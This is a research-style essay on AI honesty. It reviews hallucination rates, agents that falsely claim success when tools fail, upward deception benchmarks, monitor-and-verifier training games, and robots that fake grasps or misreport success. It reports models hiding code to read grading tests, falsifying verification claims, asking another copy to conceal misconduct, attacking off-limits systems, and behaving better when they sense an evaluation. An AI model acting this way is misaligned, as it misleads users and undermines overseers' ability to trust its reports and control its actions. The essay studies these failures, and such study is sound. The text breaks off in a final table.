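Nothing in the last step forces the model to follow its source. It may misread a good page, or prefer what it learned in training. Let s be the share of claims for which the search supplies a good source. Then

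share of false claims = s × (error rate with a source) + (1 − s) × (error rate from memory).

Suppose a model gets 10% of claims wrong from memory and 1.5% wrong when it has a source. If search supplies sources for 80% of claims, the share of false claims is 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.2%. A search engine that found a source for every claim would reduce this to 1.5%. Any further improvement would have to come from how the model uses its sources.

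### The same model with and without browsing

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests of the same models on the same prompts with browsing on and off. The prompts came from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or specific objects such as people and places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI then used an older model, o3, to list the factual claims in each answer and check them online. Two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, show the share of claims that were false.

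| Prompts | GPT-5, browsing off | GPT-5, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing reduced errors in every comparison, and it helped most with biographies, which are full of details that a model can't work out from other facts. But GPT-5 without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing on all three kinds of prompt, so whatever OpenAI changed between the two models reduced errors more than web access did.

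Part of that change came from models declining to answer more often, rather than from greater knowledge. OpenAI also tested its smaller models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini 22%, so their knowledge was about equal. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-thinking-mini only 26%, because the newer model declined to answer about half of them, as one would expect if training had weakened the incentive to guess.

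Later figures also show a benefit from browsing. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a commentary that cites Mashable's account of OpenAI's documents, reports that browsing reduced GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 10.9% to 5.8%. According to Aigazine, the 5.8% is the share of responses with at least one major error, while only 0.8% of individual claims were wrong. The rate per claim is lower because a response usually contains several claims. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports a rate with browsing below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law, tax and current news.

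Absolute rates from different documents are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, shows that 4.5% of GPT-5's claims were wrong in realistic conversations. Aigazine's figures from December give a rate of about 1.1% for the same model. The prompts, the grading or the model may have changed between August and December. The grader's verdicts also matched those of human checkers on only 75% of claims in August.

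### Errors with the source in hand

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, measures what it calls grounded hallucination, the errors a model makes about material it has been given. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports a rate of 1.4% for GPT-5, 1.49% for GPT-4o and 1.8% for GPT-4. The rate is low but fell only slightly over three generations of models, and better search would not remove these errors.

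References are a harder case because a model can invent one that looks real. A Nature article quoted by Human Progress describes a test in which GPT-5, without internet access, got 39% of its citations wrong, about half as many as GPT-4o. Academic search tools check citations against a database, which software can do without relying on the model's judgement.

Agents can also act on things they have made up. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude models tried to promote a benefits eligibility checker built by one of them, Claude Opus 4.1. In two weeks, they tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors, inventions or possible lies. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

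### Broken tools and missing images

False reports are easiest to study when a tool fails, because the agent has clear evidence that it couldn't do what the user asked. OpenAI acknowledges that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks when it hadn't. Transluce, a research laboratory, also studied o3's accounts of actions it hadn't taken. Halstead and Westover found similar behaviour in the smaller o3-mini. They asked it to carry out an algorithm exactly as written, which it couldn't do, and it claimed to have done so. They interpret its reasoning as showing deliberate deception.

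OpenAI tried to train this behaviour out of GPT-5 by giving it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks required hardware the model couldn't reach. In other tasks, the browsing tool returned only errors, or the user asked about an image that wasn't there.

OpenAI then measured how often models gave deceptive answers in similar situations. It counts an answer as deceptive if the answer misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, even if the misrepresentation serves no goal. The rates therefore measure false reporting rather than deception in the narrower sense. The table combines the GPT-5 results with those OpenAI later published for GPT-5's successors.

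| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 88.8% |
| Real conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The fall from o3 to GPT-5 is large in every row. Both models could see that the browser had failed, so better access to facts can't explain why GPT-5 reported the failure so much more often. Training that rewarded admitting failure is a more likely cause. The last row comes from a monitor that reads the models' reasoning and also counts other behaviour, such as inventing facts.

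The improvement did not extend to every test. GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing images 88.8% of the time when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of the time when the format was more flexible. OpenAI explains that the model prioritized following instructions over reporting a problem. A user who receives only an integer cannot tell from it that the image was missing.

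When a coding task didn't match the code it had been given, GPT-5.2 often tried to write the whole missing program. OpenAI considers this failure arguably benign, because the model made a real attempt instead of falsely claiming success.

OpenAI shifted towards more realistic tests for GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how researchers took past conversations with GPT-5.2, generated a new final reply with GPT-5.4 and automatically labelled any deceptive behaviour. The categories included using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, a habit OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1. The method helps detect large changes in ordinary use, but ordinary conversations contain fewer broken tools, so it provides less evidence of how an agent behaves when something goes wrong.

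With GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, false reports became harder to predict from the model's reasoning. In tests with unreliable tools, the earlier GPT-5.5 often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the requested changes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol typically recognised that its tools were unavailable and sometimes planned to say so, but its final message could still present unverified work as complete, which a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss.

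### Two hundred obstructed tasks

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, borrow a term from research on employees who hide bad news from their bosses. They say that an agent shows upward deception if

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(log, goal),

where Φ is 1 for a successful task and 0 for a failed one. In other words, the report implies success and the log shows failure. Like OpenAI's definition, this doesn't require a motive.

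One study tested eleven models on 200 new tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, each obstructed in one of five ways. The instructions never encouraged lying. GPT-5 judged the replies and counted a model as honest if it disclosed the problem or the true source of its answer.

| Obstacle | What counts as upward deception | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| File readers don't work | Answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
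| File doesn't contain the answer | Answers without saying so | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| File is unreadable, but a similarly named one is nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| No download tool | Doesn't report the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| File to download doesn't exist | Doesn't report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

The second row is the most relevant to grounding. The file reader returned the whole document, but the document did not contain the answer, and agents hid this more often than they hid a broken reader. In one medical case, an agent could not find a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto but still gave a specific number with a plausible explanation.

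When the file they were asked to download did not exist, some agents invented one, saved it under the requested name and passed it off as real in an average of 45% of cases. They could then read and analyse the invented file. To the user, this would look like a successful search followed by a well-sourced answer.

GPT-5 never hid the failure when the file did not exist, which Guo and colleagues credit to OpenAI's honesty training. But it answered without reporting the failure in 62.5% of tasks with broken file readers, compared with 11% in OpenAI's own test with a broken browser. The gap shows that a low score on one broken-tool test doesn't guarantee a low score on another. It doesn't measure how well the training carried over to new tasks, because the prompts and scoring differed.

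Routine features of a prompt made a large difference. Guo and colleagues chose three of the more deceptive models and changed the instructions:

| Change | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Ask only for the download, with no follow-up task | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60% |
| Tell the agent not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25% | 83.3% → 50% | 77.5% → 30% |

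The first row matches OpenAI's experience with missing images. A format that accepts only an answer prevents an honest report, so some of these failures are partly the fault of whoever designed the format. They would be easy to fix by adding an option such as "could not read the file". The rest are harder to excuse, because between a quarter and a half of replies still hid the problem after an explicit instruction to report it.

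Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look complete and that agents treat an error message as a minor setback. Their experiment doesn't test either explanation because it changes the prompts, not the training.

### Paying a monitor to find cheating

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, did change the training. They first trained small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, under a judge who sees the result but not how the agent got it. As the theory of partly informed judges predicts, such a judge can end up rewarding misconduct. They then added two more participants:

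- A monitor reads the full log and either accuses the agent of something specific, quoting its evidence, or reports that it found nothing.
- A verifier checks the accusation against the log and gives it a score, V.

The monitor's payoff is V. The agent's payoff is

R − λ × max(0, V),

where R is the judge's reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. With V limited to values between −1 and 1, the ideal payoffs are:

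| What happens | Monitor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cheats and the monitor proves it | 1 | R − λ |
| The agent cheats and the monitor misses it | −1 | R |
| The agent is honest and the monitor clears it | 0 | R |
| The agent is honest and the monitor accuses it | −1 | R |

Suppose an agent can look up forbidden answers for a certain reward of 1, or search honestly for an average reward of 0.4. If a monitor catches a share q of cheating and the penalty is λ = 1.5, the average reward for cheating is 1 − 1.5q. This is higher than the reward for honest search when q is below 0.4. Cheating yields 0.55 on average if the monitor catches 30% of cases, and −0.35 if it catches 90%.

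A fixed monitor may start above that threshold and fall below it as the agent finds excuses that work. Li and colleagues observed this in training, where deception declined at first and then rose sharply. They address it by continuing to train the monitor and updating it faster than the agent.

They prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the game's only stable outcomes are ones in which the agent is honest and the monitor is accurate, provided that some honest strategy achieves the best true result. If the verifier makes errors of size ε, the monitor still prefers the correct choice when ε is below ½. Without errors, that choice scores at least 1 more than any alternative, and the errors narrow this gap by at most 2ε. The penalty must also still outweigh the gains from cheating.

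The experiments used three tasks. In a role-play, the agent is a professional with a bad motive or a hidden mistake, and a user asks about it. In SearchQA, the agent answers factual questions by searching, but can also access forbidden correct answers. In WebShop, it buys products from a simulated shop with 1.18 million items and can take shortcuts with two restricted tools. The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B.

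| Measure | Before training | Trained for success | With a fixed monitor | With a trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: deceptive replies | 69.0% | 30.9% | 80.1% | 7.2% |
| SearchQA: used forbidden answers | 0.1% | 100% | 37.0% | 0% |
| SearchQA: hid that it had done so | 0% | 5.2% | 4.1% | 0% |
| SearchQA: succeeded honestly | 33.2% | 0% | 35.1% | 47.4% |
| WebShop: restricted tool uses per episode | 1.38 | 1.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
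| WebShop: succeeded honestly | 0% | 0% | 76.6% | 85.9% |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, training for success drove deception to nearly 100% only in SearchQA, where all three models learned to use the forbidden answers almost every time. In WebShop, the models were already using the restricted tools before training. In the role-play, deception rose in one model and fell in the other two. These figures don't support the paper's claim that training drove deception to nearly 100% in every task.

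SearchQA also shows that cheating and lying about it are different problems, because training for success taught the agents to break a rule far more thoroughly than to hide that they had broken it. Qwen3-8B used the forbidden answers every time but passed them off as ordinary search results in only 5.2% of cases. The two smaller models passed them off this way in 7.4% and 14.6% of cases.

The trained monitor did well on all three tasks, although the role-play results have wide margins of error. Agents also succeeded more often by honest means, since they could no longer rely on the shortcut. A 3-billion-parameter monitor worked about as well on the 8-billion-parameter agent, which is encouraging for efforts to supervise strong models with weaker ones.

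An accusation counts only if the monitor can quote evidence for it from the log, so anything the log doesn't record goes unpunished. In the SmartVault, this monitor too would miss a theft that no sensor recorded. The limitation is less severe for tool-using agents because their actions pass through software that can record them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

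The cheating made Sol's ability hard to measure. METR estimates how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

In one of OpenAI's own examples, Sol edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When someone challenged this, it found that its script had simply assigned the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that serious misbehaviour occurred in about one in 400 simulated coding tasks drawn from the work of OpenAI's staff.

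Yet in simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But it overstepped its instructions more in long coding tasks, which OpenAI attributes partly to greater persistence.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. It is more capable than Sol, so if capability alone made agents less honest, its record should have been worse. The comparisons in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show the opposite:

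| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Tasks with milder flags | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tried to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Ignored the spirit of a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels in Apollo Research's test | 36% | 0.17% |

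Most of the serious flags concern actions rather than reports. In one case, Astra found a secret key and used it to read messages without asking permission. Two other tests measure false reports more directly. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to say so.

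OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. It taught Astra to apply its rules of conduct to many practical examples, and it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks. It built the tests with blocked commands and access restrictions only after training ended, so Astra can't have trained on them. These results are evidence that training can improve conduct while capability rises, but they don't show which changes were responsible.

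### Fewer flags and less revealing reasoning

When METR tested Sol, it had found the model's faults reassuring in one respect, because a company that detects clumsy cheating might also detect something worse. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared included an attempt by Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct.

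Astra's results give some grounds for this concern. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness that the models wrote down therefore can't explain the remaining difference, though awareness they left unwritten might.

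Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore considers Astra's low rate of misconduct weak evidence about its alignment, even though Astra falsified labels far less often than Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute's results are harder to explain as a model behaving well because it thinks it is being watched. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited its use more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute can't tell whether it would have done the same to real targets.

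Another problem with the flags in the coding simulation is that OpenAI assigned them by judging each model's reasoning, and Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from misconduct that the monitor missed. The tests of blocked commands and off-limits systems are less exposed to this problem because they measure what the model did. The tests of false reports are also less exposed, because a checker can compare the final message with the record of what the tools returned.

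## What embodied agents and robots show

A robot often gets no error message when it fails. If an agent requests a file that doesn't exist, software reports the problem in words, but a robot that drops a cup has to detect this from its camera images or joint readings. Still, physical feedback doesn't depend on what the robot or its users believe, since a cup the robot hasn't gripped stays on the table regardless. LeCun's case for learning from the physical world relies on such feedback. However, training often rewards a robot for what people think it did, so physical feedback may not be enough to keep it honest.

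### The hand that seemed to grasp

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes training simulated robots by reinforcement learning from human preferences. A person repeatedly picked the better of two short video clips, and the robot's reward came from a function fitted to those choices. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of experience. People gave feedback on only about 0.1% of an agent's interactions with its environment, so the learned reward function had to stand in for their judgement the rest of the time.

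OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

A made-up example shows why training would favour this. Suppose raters approve of every real grasp and 90% of fake ones. Early in training, the hand manages a real grasp in 20% of attempts but can fake one by getting in front of the camera in 95%. Trying to grasp then gets an average approval of 0.20, while faking gets 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever behaviour gets more approval, so the hand learns to fake grasps.

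The hand's controller only has to repeat whatever scored well, as in the cases of partial observability that Lang and colleagues analysed. It doesn't need to represent the rater, the camera or the idea of a false belief.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. If raters then approved only 10% of fakes, posing would earn 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, less than an honest attempt. The simulated physics had not changed, but the fact that the object had never moved could not influence training until the raters could see it.

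### Robots that evolved light signals

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten small robots in an arena three metres square, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. There was no human judge for the robots to deceive. Both sources gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was on the food disc and lost one if it was on the poison disc.

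Each robot could also switch on a blue light that other robots could see. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that signaled where the food was attracted rivals that might push it away.

A small neural network controlled each robot, and 30 genes set the strengths of its connections. The genes were random at first, so blue light had no meaning. After each round, the researchers selected 20% of the robots and mixed and mutated their genes to make the next generation. They repeated this for 500 generations.

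They varied whether a colony consisted of clones or of unrelated robots, and whether selection favoured the best individuals or all the members of the best colonies. They ran each combination 20 times and compared the results with colonies whose blue lights did not work.

| Colony members | Selection favours | Signals that evolved | Effect of the lights on foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Light near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Better |
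| Clones | Best individuals | Light near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Light near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Light away from food | Worse |

In the last group, robots tended to light up when they were far from the food, yet other robots approached blue light in 17 of the 20 runs. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved early on, when robots flashed at random. Because robots gathered at the food, the area around it was brightest, so approaching blue light helped them find it. A robot could later draw competitors away from the food by shining its light somewhere else.

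A rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton explains the pattern. A gene for helping others spreads if

r × b > c,

where r is the relatedness between helper and recipients, b is their benefit and c is the helper's cost. Suppose that a food signal costs the signaller 3 points and earns its colony-mates 12 in total. Among clones, r is 1 and the signal pays, because 12 is more than 3. Among unrelated robots, r is 0 and the signaller just loses 3 points. If selection compares whole colonies, however, the signal leaves the colony 9 points better off, so it can spread even among unrelated robots.

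The robots in all four groups had the same bodies, sensors and arena. Their signals helped or misled others depending on whether the robots shared an interest in finding food.

### Hiding what a body gives away

The body did matter in one respect, because a robot that sits at the food and flashes at random reveals where the food is, even though its flashes carry no message. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) measured how much unrelated robots that competed as individuals gave away like this.

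The researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked these by how much blue light they contained. They then recorded w₁ to w₄, the shares of time that the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. The information in the light is

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −Σ w ln w.

The measure I is 0 if the light gives no clue to the food's direction and 1 if it gives the direction perfectly. For example, if the food lies in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, I is 0.12. I peaked at about this level in generation 16. The robots then evolved to switch off their lights near the food, and I fell sharply.

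Signaling near the food never stopped entirely. As the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, so a robot gained less by keeping its light off. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up more than half the time they were there.

*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes a follow-up experiment with groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness. Signals became more reliable as relatedness rose, with a correlation of 0.58. How often the robots signalled did not correlate significantly with relatedness, so frequent signalling was not a sign of honesty.

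They also ran a version in which robots could not see blue light. Among unrelated robots, the lights were a more reliable guide to food in this version than when robots could see them. Robots gained nothing by hiding information that no other robot could use.

### Animals and costly signals

Animals show a similar pattern. Floreano and colleagues point out that the most sophisticated communication usually occurs among close relatives, as in the chemical signals of social insects. They consider humans an exception, perhaps because people return favours and care about their reputations. Where interests conflict, animals deceive one another often enough that Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne drew up a classification of primate deception in 1988.

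An animal's body limits what it can hide. Mitri and colleagues give the example of a small rodent on the forest floor at night. It can evolve to avoid noisy ground, but it can't move silently, so it always makes some sound that an owl can hear.

Some signals stay honest because they handicap the animal that sends them. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a display can be reliable evidence of quality if it imposes a burden that a weak animal can't bear. Suppose an animal gains 4 points if others believe it is strong, but loses 2 points by displaying if it is strong and 6 if it is weak. Overall, a strong animal gains 2 by displaying and a weak one loses 2, so only strong animals display.

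A penalty for signalling keeps signals honest only if it is higher for cheats than for honest signallers. Mitri and colleagues deducted 0.04 points for each moment that a robot's lights were on, wherever the robot was, and relatedness affected reliability much as it had without the penalty. A robot likewise loses no more by falsely reporting that it has finished a task than by reporting it truthfully, unless somebody checks and penalises false reports.

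### Deception through movement

These robots had about 30 connections each and no concept of belief, so they deceived one another only in the sense biologists mean when they call a moth's misleading colours deceptive. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which process images as well as text and can reason about what others have seen.

The researchers built a version of the game Among Us inside Minecraft. Two of the eight players are secretly imposters, who try to kill the six crewmates without being caught. The crewmates win by completing their missions or voting out both imposters. Players can't talk while they move around. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors each speak up to three times and then vote on who to eject.

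Two of the researchers studied 48 games and listed 23 kinds of deceptive act. Eleven are physical, such as pretending to work on a mission, and twelve are verbal, such as inventing an alibi. A language model then labelled hundreds more games, and its labels matched human labels nearly as well as the two researchers' labels matched each other. The model could also read a private note in which the imposter stated the purpose of each move.

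In the main comparison, twelve models played 1,152 matches. The instructions gave each model the rules and its role but no advice on how to deceive. The models' win rates as imposters ranged from 36.5% to 70.8%, and those that played well as imposters also tended to play well as crewmates. The three most successful imposters faked 12.6 missions per game on average, compared with 1.9 for the three least successful.

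Ahn and colleagues conclude that physical deception contributed more to winning than verbal deception, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In an earlier set of 192 matches, the act most closely associated with winning was killing when no one was watching, but imposters win by killing, so any successful kill would be associated with victory. Faking missions had almost no relation to winning. The crewmates won 105 of the matches, 98 by completing missions and only 7 by voting out both imposters. Since imposters seldom lost by being voted out, even a very good liar had little advantage.

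A better picture of the world made deception possible by making agents more competent in general. In ten trial games, imposters with only a first-person view killed nobody. They became effective when the software also gave them a full map with each player's last known position. Crewmates were equally helpless without the map, so its benefit was not specific to deception.

Because the rules reward imposters for deceiving people, the game can't show whether having a body makes a model more or less inclined to be honest. It does show that a model with a body can mislead people in ways that a transcript of its words would not record.

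### Robots that declare success

Outside games, the most common failing is a robot reporting that a job is done when it isn't. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) connected two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, to simulated robot arms. The 30 tasks included building a toy house from a picture and finding a fake coin with a balance. An agent could declare the task complete, give up or run out of time, and a separate program checked whether it had succeeded.

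Claude Code declared success in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex in 70.9%. The failures were often visible in the final images that the agent had already received. A fresh judge shown only those images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model starting with an empty context. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking again, and Codex 92.1%.

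These agents had the evidence but apparently didn't use it. In the modest sense of "know" from the first section, many may not have known that they had failed, which makes carelessness a better explanation than concealment. They still misreported their confidence by presenting unchecked results as finished. Astra had been far more likely than its predecessor to admit that a search tool was unavailable, but its record with robots suggests that willingness to report an explicit error doesn't help much when the agent has to find the error itself.

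The researchers also varied how Claude Code gave its commands, with 90 attempts for each method. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| How the agent controls the robot | Successes | Failures | Failures declared a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 52 | 38 | 27 (71%) |
| A fixed sequence of actions | 59 | 31 | 24 (77%) |
| A program that can look and adjust | 68 | 22 | 19 (86%) |

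With better control, the agent failed less often, so its false claims fell from 27 to 19. But it misreported a larger share of the failures that remained, possibly because a program that looks and adjusts corrects the obvious failures and leaves the ones that are hard to see.

Automatic checks on each grasp and placement did little to reduce false claims. In 60 attempts without them, agents made 14 false claims. They made 13 when the software reported failed actions, and 15 when it also retried them. An agent can complete every action and still fail the task. On a real robot arm, for instance, a program written by Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them, then wrongly reported that the task was complete.

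### Seeing what ought to be there

Asking a model about somebody else's work is one way to tell a self-serving report from a mistaken one. In *FailBench* (2026), Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan showed 13 models recordings of 2,197 robot attempts, most of them real, and asked whether each had succeeded. The best model averaged 77% across successes and failures, where guessing would score 50%. No model exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depended on whether two parts had made contact.

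The researchers read the reasoning of Gemma 4 31B, one of the best models, and found that it tended to judge unclear cases as successes. In one video, a robot drops an apple while moving it to a bowl, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Gemma had nothing to gain from the robot's success, so a similar bias could produce many of the false claims in RUIBench without any motive to deceive. However, the researchers read only a small share of the errors, and two of the other models judged almost everything a failure.

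Training on robots did not solve the problem. Two models trained for robot work scored 61% and 54%, below most of the general-purpose models. Five others, trained to detect robot failures, all did worse than the models they were built from, some slightly and some clearly.

Models also invent objects when an instruction implies they exist. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models written descriptions of simulated homes and asked them to set goals for a household robot. When the home contained none of the objects a task needed, 37.6% of the objects named by Llama 3.3 70B did not exist, compared with 1.5% under ordinary conditions. When asked to turn on a missing washing machine, some models turned on the shower instead of refusing. In a small further test, models that received an image as well as text invented fewer objects. One would expect this benefit from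 grounding, since it corrects a false picture of the room.

A robot's explanation of its actions can be unreliable too. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, asked people to evaluate the reasoning of a leading self-driving model and found that better reasoning did not consistently go with better driving. They then trained a model with rewards for reasoning that matched what it observed and was coherent from step to step. It scored 18% higher on faithfulness than a model trained only to reduce driving errors. Both models learned to drive, so the difference came from also rewarding the explanation.

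### The missing comparison

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an honesty test that compares the same system with and without a body. Researchers could run one by letting a model control a robot in one condition and giving it a written log of the same events in the other. They would then ask it the same questions in both conditions, with the same reasons to exaggerate. Most studies use simulations, and none of the studies described here separates the effect of a body from the effects of the model, the task and the reward.

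The closest experiment tests a robot's actions rather than its statements. *ReViP* (2026) describes a real robot that uses camera images and signals about its own body position to pick up a cup and carry it to a target. The researchers created situations in which the body signals indicated that the robot had grasped the cup while the camera showed that it had not. The robot tended to rely on the body signals and continue to the target without the cup. When the researchers blanked out those signals, the robot relied more on the camera and made this mistake less often, but its success rate in normal use fell from 70% to 40%.

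## Can checkable facts train honest answers about uncheckable ones?

The program that scored the robots in RUIBench could check whether a toy house was standing, so developers could have used it to reward accurate reports as well as good building. Grounding might help with honesty indirectly, because sensors, tool logs and databases give trainers facts to compare a system's statements with, though they don't make the system honest by themselves. Trainers could reward honesty where they can check it and hope it carries over to questions where they can't.

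Paul Christiano describes this hope in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He writes that many optimists expect sufficiently smart models to learn to report their beliefs honestly rather than game the training objective. He avoided relying on this, partly because he feared the opposite. A model that is honest only where someone could catch it lying earns the same reward in training as one that is always honest, just as the human simulator and the direct translator fit the same labels.

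To answer this objection, an experiment has to train a model on questions people can check, then test it on questions where its trainers gave no feedback and would have accepted a dishonest answer. The model also has to know the answers to the test questions, or the test measures ability instead of honesty.

### Proper scoring rules

One way to reward honesty is to ask for a confidence along with each answer and score both. With a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

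Suppose someone asks a model when a bridge opened, and its answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Overstating or understating confidence therefore increases the penalty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this penalty from the usual point for a correct answer:

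reward = a − (q − a)².

If the answer about the bridge has a 70% chance of being right, the model does best by saying so:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A model that reports its true confidence p expects a reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so it also has a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right. Some proper scoring rules don't provide this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with an even chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could get 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence.

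However, a records the grader's verdict, which may be wrong. Suppose the SmartVault's system assigns a probability near 100% to the diamond being gone, but a 90% probability to its owners marking "safe" as correct. Answering "safe" with 90% confidence scores 0.9² = 0.81 on average, while answering "stolen" scores at most 0.1² = 0.01. A proper scoring rule therefore trains a model to be honest about what the grader will decide, which makes it honest about the world only if the grader is right.

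### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from different paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

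To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.37 means the two differed by 37 percentage points on average.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
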